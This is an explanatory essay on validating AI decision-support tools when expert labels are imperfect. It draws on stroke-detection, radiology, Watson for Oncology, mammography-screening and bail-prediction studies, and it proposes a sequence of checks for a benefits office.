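BrainScan is commercial software that looks for strokes on CT scans of the head. Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues tested it on 1,419 scans from a Bulgarian hospital in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (2026). The reference standard was the consensus of two radiologists who had not seen the software's output, supplemented where possible by later scans and the patient's progress. These are the results for ischaemic strokes, which are caused by a blocked artery.

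| | Reference: stroke | Reference: no stroke |
|---|---|---|
| **BrainScan: stroke** | 119 | 2 |
| **BrainScan: no stroke** | 82 | 1,216 |

BrainScan found 119 of 201 strokes, a sensitivity of 59.2%. The researchers then estimated how this figure would change if the reference was sometimes wrong. They corrected the table for nine combinations of reference sensitivity and specificity, assuming that the reference's errors were unrelated to BrainScan's.

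Only three of the nine combinations were possible, all with a reference sensitivity of 99%. They gave corrected sensitivities for BrainScan of 59.6%, 63.1% and 72.8%. The other six, with a reference sensitivity of 95% or 97%, produced negative numbers of patients. In a second analysis, the researchers drew 50,000 combinations at random, centred on a reference sensitivity of 92%, and only 15 were possible.

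BrainScan flagged 121 scans, and only two of those were healthy according to the reference. If the reference missed 5% of strokes regardless of what BrainScan found, it should have missed about six of the strokes that BrainScan flagged. Halil and colleagues conclude that the reference must detect more than about 98.3% of strokes and that their results are therefore robust.

That conclusion assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is doubtful here. Early strokes can be faint or invisible on this kind of scan, so BrainScan and the radiologists are likely to miss some of the same ones. If so, BrainScan flagged mainly the obvious strokes, and the radiologists' success with those is weak evidence of how many faint ones they missed. If both missed another 50 strokes that were never found, the table would be the same, but BrainScan's true sensitivity would be 119/251, or 47%, and the correction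 would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Follow-up scans make such a large number less likely, but the researchers do not report how many patients had them.

The impossible results are still useful because they show that the researchers' original expectations cannot all be right. Either the reference is much more accurate than 92%, or its errors are related to the software's, but the table alone is not enough to determine which.

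### The information that has to come from outside

With good assumptions, these methods can correct for a known error rate, identify raters who seem careless, and show how far a conclusion depends on the quality of the labels. But an evaluator needs evidence from outside the decisions to justify the assumptions. The correction formulas require a study of the expert's accuracy, while latent class models require a reason to believe that the raters err independently, or knowledge of which ones err together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly concludes that an evaluator needs answers with trusted labels to learn how often an LLM judge is right, or in which direction it errs.

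A small sample of verified cases can provide much of this evidence. If the benefits office fully investigates 200 randomly chosen claims and finds that the program decided 180 correctly, the program's accuracy is 90%, give or take about four points. Caseworkers' mistakes don't affect this estimate. The office can also check whether the program and the caseworkers got the same claims wrong.

However, the sample would contain only about 20 invalid claims. If the program caught 12 of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The office could investigate more of the claims that someone flagged, as long as it weights the results and still checks some that nobody flagged. It could also use the verified claims to set the starting assumptions of a latent class model, then add the thousands of unverified decisions. This would make the estimate more precise if the model describes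 the errors correctly.

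## Do systems that match experts work well in use?

A sample of verified claims can show a benefits office how often its program is right, but not what will happen once caseworkers use it. Most of the evidence about the effects of use comes from medicine, where hospitals have tried systems that scored well elsewhere and researchers have sometimes tracked how the patients fared.

### Five radiology tools in one hospital

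*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) gives a fuller account of the eleven months the researchers spent watching managers choose AI tools in the radiology department of a major US hospital. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews. The 23 managers were radiologists themselves, so they were better qualified than most buyers to judge such software.

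The managers began with the published scores, most of which were AUCs (areas under the curve). An AUC is the probability that a tool rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The brain tumour scores measure how well the tool's outlines overlap with the experts'. The managers were satisfied with these scores and then tested five tools on the hospital's own cases.

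| Tool | Published score | Reference for the published score | Reference in the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumours | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | Outlines by four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimates bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
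| Sorts chest X-rays by urgency | 0.90–0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
| Finds cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one breast radiologist |
| Classifies breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Tissue results, or a physician's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist |

All five tools disappointed in their pilots. When the managers saw the brain tool's output on a screen, one said, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it." The paper describes the pilots in the managers' words rather than figures, so it is hard to tell how far each tool fell short.

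Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment with a distinction between "know-what" and "know-how". A label records what an expert concluded, for example that a lesion is malignant. It leaves out how the expert dealt with uncertainty, perhaps by looking at last year's images, ordering another scan or asking a colleague. Software trained only on labels learns none of this. The ultrasound tool, for instance, worked from two cropped images and had no other information about the patient. The radiologists in the mammogram tool's published comparison had to work without earlier images, which would be malpractice with a real patient.

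The managers then began to doubt their own labels. They looked at one of the hospital's brain tumour outlines and found that they would each have drawn it differently, because neuroradiologists use several methods that give different results. The manager in charge of the bone-age pilot admitted that they had no idea how consistent the hospital's experts were.

This explanation is plausible, but the pilots cannot confirm it because most of the comparison relied on local experts' labels. A poor result shows that a tool disagreed with one or two radiologists at this hospital. For the two breast tools, the pilot reference was weaker than the published one, which came from biopsies or follow-up. (The paper's abstract says that experts provided the labels for every tool, but its table contradicts this.) One manager said that the mammogram tool and the radiologist had both often been wrong.

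There are also simpler explanations. The bone-age tool's developers had tested it only in their own hospital, and radiologists elsewhere may follow a different atlas of hand X-rays. The brain tool was trained on clean research images. Its obvious mistake of marking the scalp as tumour seems more likely to come from unfamiliar images than from any subtlety in how experts handle uncertainty.

The hospital nevertheless went ahead with three of the five tools. The managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would be an improvement, and they hoped the bone-age tool would help them explore a task with no agreed standard. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so false alarms would do little harm as long as the tool didn't miss urgent cases. The future of the breast tools was less clear. The ultrasound tool also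 took extra time because a radiologist had to draw boxes around every lesion.

These decisions depended more on what each tool would be used for than on how often it matched the experts. Similarly, a benefits office might accept a program that ranks claims by urgency, even if it would never let that program refuse a claim.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted treatment options for cancer patients into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". According to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the news outlet STAT published in Scientific American, a couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the system on the treatments they preferred rather than on which patients had lived longest. In one session, they had to decide what Watson should recommend for bladder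 cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, although they had little evidence for any option.

Most public research on Watson measured how often it agreed with doctors. Typically, a hospital entered the details of past patients and compared Watson's advice with the decisions of its tumour board, a group of specialists who choose treatments together. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) reported 93% agreement on 638 breast cancers at the Manipal cancer centre in Bengaluru, India.

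That figure depends on the board's second review of some cases. The board had made its original decisions between 2014 and 2016, and Watson gave its advice in 2016. Because treatments had changed in the meantime, the board reconsidered every case where it had disagreed with Watson, without seeing Watson's answer. This was a reasonable way to deal with the time gap, but the board did not reconsider the cases where it had agreed, so the review could only raise the agreement rate. In an early account of the study, IBM reported 73% agreement with the original decisions and 90% after the review, so the review removed almost two thirds of the disagreements.

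The agreement rate also depends on what counts as a match. The Manipal study counted a case as agreement if the board's treatment was in either of Watson's first two categories, "recommended" and "for consideration". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) had full data on 1,738 patients from seven studies. The doctors' treatment was "recommended" for 55% of them and "for consideration" for another 29%. Agreement was therefore 84% if the second category counted as a match and 55% otherwise. With the looser definition, a system can raise its agreement rate by listing more options.

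Zhou and colleagues also found large differences between cancers and between stages of the disease. These figures use the looser definition.

| Cancer | Agreement, stages I–III | Agreement, stage IV |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Colorectal | 91.2% | 74.8% |
| Stomach | 68.8% | 41.9% |
| Lung | 63.0% | 90.8% |

Agreement varied between hospitals and countries too. For breast cancer, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites rates of 93% in India, 79% in China and 76% in Thailand. For colorectal cancer, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* found 66.9% agreement among 175 patients, while *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% among 250 patients in Shanghai. Scientific American reports that a Danish hospital found about 33% agreement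 and decided not to buy the system.

Much of this variation had little to do with the quality of Watson's advice. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied 235 patients with stomach cancer in Qingdao, China, and found 54.5% agreement. Fifty-five patients had received SOX, a drug combination common in China but not among Watson's options. Counting SOX as a reasonable alternative would have raised agreement to 77.9%.

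### What the Watson studies showed about patients

Tian and colleagues also found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. After they adjusted for the stage of the cancer and two other features of the tumour, the death rate in the matching group was still about 37% of the rate in the other group.

This is weaker evidence for Watson than it looks, because the doctors had chosen every treatment without its advice. The study compares patients who happened to receive a treatment on Watson's list with patients who did not. Sicker patients may have been more likely to need an unusual treatment, and adjusting for stage removes only part of that difference. Among patients with stage IV cancer, survival did not differ significantly between the two groups. SOX patients also made up more than half of the non-matching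 group, yet Tian and colleagues cite earlier research that found SOX similarly safe and effective. If that research is right, the choice of drugs cannot easily explain why the non-matching group did so much worse.

A hospital in Bangkok tested the quality of the advice more directly. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, paired Watson's recommendation for each patient with the treatment the patient's doctor had chosen. The two were identical in 166 of the 313 pairs. A panel of oncologists judged the other 147 pairs without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

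| Panel's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both treatments acceptable | 53 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the doctor's unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

Watson's option was therefore unacceptable in 75 pairs and the doctor's in 47. The panel defined "acceptable" as following the hospital's own practices, which favoured the doctors. Even so, it rejected both treatments in almost a fifth of the pairs it reviewed. In one case of rectal cancer, both were out of date. The panel did not review the identical pairs, so nobody knows how many of those it would have rejected.

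STAT found no clinical trial of Watson and no independent study of whether it helped patients, although more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, Andrew Norden, then IBM's deputy health chief, said that the Manipal study was not designed to show whether the doctors or the machine were right, but that 90% agreement validated the system as useful. He also told STAT that a trial was as unnecessary as a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because almost everyone dies without a parachute, whereas cancer patients without Watson still had their doctors' advice, which was often the same as Watson's.

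The Danish hospital's decision had the same weakness as IBM's marketing. Low agreement was a good reason to expect that its doctors would not use Watson much, but it did not show whose treatments were better.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers can compare what happens to people with and without the system, which avoids having to judge who was right in each case. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that did this with about 106,000 women, randomly divided into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

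The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

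Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would count as no worse than standard screening, so the AI narrowly met that standard.

The share of cancers detected at screening improved by a statistically significant amount, but this share can rise without any fall in interval cancers. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. The published rates imply roughly 338 screening cancers and 82 interval cancers with AI, and 262 and 93 without it. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections would still have raised the share from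 73.8% to 338/431, or 78.4%.

Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. The interval cancers in the AI group included fewer invasive ones (75 versus 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 versus 48), which is encouraging but does not show whether fewer women will die.

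The trial is still much better evidence than an agreement rate. It tested the AI and the radiologists together, so its results include any cases where radiologists followed bad advice or ignored good advice. Those results apply to this way of using the AI, and a clinic that replaced both readers with it could get very different results.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Outcomes also have faults as a reference standard. They may be known only for some cases, because an earlier human decision determined which cases could be observed. For example, a judge may decide whether someone who has been arrested waits for trial at home or in jail. The court can find out whether they come back for their hearing only if the judge releases them. Researchers call such data selective labels.

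Selective labels make it hard to test a program that recommends whom to release. Suppose it would release someone whom the judge jailed. An evaluator could estimate what that person would have done if released by looking at released defendants of the same age with the same charge and criminal record. But the judge may have jailed this person because of something not in the file, such as a threat in court. The released defendants would then be safer than this one, and the program would look better than it is.

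In 2018 Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of bail decisions in New York City that dealt with part of this problem by using differences between judges. Which judge hears a case there depends largely on who is on duty, so judges see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others. The method works as follows:

1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. The court knows what all of them did.
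2. Rank them by the program's predicted risk, and suppose that the riskiest had gone to jail. Continue until the share still free is the same as for a stricter group of judges.
3. Compare how many of the people still free failed to appear in court with the number for the stricter judges.

The program jails only people whom a judge had released, so the comparison uses only observed outcomes. Suppose each group of judges sees 1,000 defendants.

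| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 90 |
| Strict judges | 800 | 70 |
| Lenient judges, with the program jailing 100 more | 800 | 50 |

The strict judges jail 100 more people than the lenient ones, which prevents 20 failures to appear. Jailing 100 more people chosen by the program instead prevents 40.

In the real data, the program's selections were also better than those of the stricter judges. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using it could reduce failures to appear by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to about 42% without increasing failures to appear. These larger estimates involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on assumptions about how those people would have behaved.

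The comparison between judges has limits too. It cannot show whether the program would be right to release someone even the lenient judges jailed. It also assumes that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at using information not in the file. But it reveals improvements that an agreement rate would count as errors.

A benefits office has the same problem if it investigates only the claims that caseworkers flag. It can solve the problem more easily than a court can, because it can investigate some of the other claims at random, while a court could hardly release defendants at random to see who returns to court.

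### Outcomes that stand in for something else

Even a complete record of outcomes may measure the wrong thing. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate, with help from a program that estimates risk by predicting whether the authorities will remove the child from home. Removal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for whether the child is at risk, which is what the call workers want to know.

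The proxy misses children who are in danger but whose families could be helped without separation. A visit can also make a child safer, so a correct decision to investigate may look like a false alarm because the child stays at home. If call workers came to rely on the program's score, they might investigate mainly families whose children they expected to be removed.

A proxy can also be unfair to a whole group. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their health costs. In the United States, Black patients often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so the program could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients even if it predicted costs perfectly.

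De-Arteaga and colleagues propose combining experts' decisions with outcomes. Each report at the hotline had been decided by one call worker, so they could not simply check whether several workers agreed. Instead they:

1. trained a model to predict what the call workers would decide;
2. estimated how much each prediction depended on each worker's past decisions;
3. treated the workers as consistent if the model was confident and its prediction did not depend on only one or a few of them;
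4. trained the final model on the workers' decisions in the consistent cases and on observed outcomes in the rest.

The combined model was significantly more precise on cases that the workers treated as high risk but that the removal record did not fully capture.

The method can also help with selective labels. If call workers never investigate a certain kind of report, the model has no outcomes to learn from, so it learns from the workers' decisions instead. This is useful if the workers are right, but risky because nobody has checked whether they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be consistent because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone cannot rule this out. They suggest comparing how the decisions affect different demographic groups, which may give reason to suspect a shared error or bias but cannot show whether there is one. The method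 would have treated the selectors at St George's as a consistent group worth learning from.

### Delay and cost

Outcomes can also take years to measure. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. A developer may replace its software several times in that period, and evidence about an old version may not apply to the current one.

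Trials that measure rare outcomes must also be very large. By a standard calculation, if the true rates matched those observed in Sweden, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% reduction in interval cancers. No hospital could pay for a trial that size each time it bought software. Expert agreement will therefore remain part of most evaluations, and evaluators should use it for the questions they can answer quickly with it.

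### An order of checks

A benefits office can start with cheap checks and run expensive ones only if the program passes. Before any testing, it should ask the seller how the program was trained. Warwick Business School's advice to managers, written by one of the radiology study's researchers, is to find out who labelled the data, how expert they were, what evidence they used, and how closely the data match the buyer's own cases. If the labels came from caseworkers who never saw a bank statement, the office knows before testing that the program is likely to miss things that only bank statements would show.

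In **silent running**, the program processes real claims as they arrive, but caseworkers don't see its answers. This costs little and cannot harm a claimant. It quickly exposes gross failures, like the brain tool's mistakes with the scalp, and measures how often caseworkers independently agree with the program. Suppose they agree on 9,200 of 10,000 claims.

Investigators review a random 200 of the 800 claims on which the program and the caseworker disagreed, and a random 300 of the 9,200 on which they agreed, without knowing who decided what. Suppose they find that the program was right on 110 of the 200 disputed claims, and that both were wrong on nine of the 300 others.

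| | Share of all claims | Program right | Caseworkers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 8% | 55% | 45% |
| Agreements | 92% | 97% | 97% |
| All claims | 100% | 93.6% | 92.8% |

The program seems slightly more accurate than the caseworkers, although a difference this small could be due to chance. The review also suggests that the program shares about 276 of its 636 errors with the caseworkers. This estimate is based on only nine errors, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 130 to 520.

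Verified follow-up can catch mistakes that come to light only later, such as when tax records reveal a second income or a tribunal restores a benefit. The office should choose which outcomes to track before it sees the results. It should track more than one because each is only a proxy; the amount of money recovered, for example, does not show how many people were wrongly refused. The program should still run silently at this stage so that its advice cannot affect the outcomes.

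In a trial, caseworkers in randomly chosen offices would see the program's advice while those in other offices work as before. The trial should measure what the program is meant to improve, such as the share of correct final decisions and how long claimants wait for their money. Suppose 10% of final decisions are wrong without the program and 8% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the trial would need about 3,200 verified claims in each group, and more in practice because claims from the same office tend to be alike. That is expensive, but much cheaper than the screening trial because wrong decisions are far more common than interval cancers.

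An office should run the trial before it uses the program's advice to stop people's payments, though it might reasonably skip the trial if it only wants to sort its queue.

To monitor the system after launch, the office continues to investigate a random sample of claims. If it checks 100 claims a month and the normal error rate is 6%, it could raise an alarm whenever it finds 12 or more errors in a month. This would produce a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 16%, the first month's sample would trigger the alarm almost nine times out of ten. Smaller changes would take longer to detect, as would problems affecting only a small group of claimants, so the office should also combine several months of results and break them down by type of claim.

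The office could have caseworkers decide another small sample of cases before they see the program's advice, to check whether they are starting to defer to it more. When the law, the claim form or the software changes, the office should first run the new version without showing caseworkers its advice.
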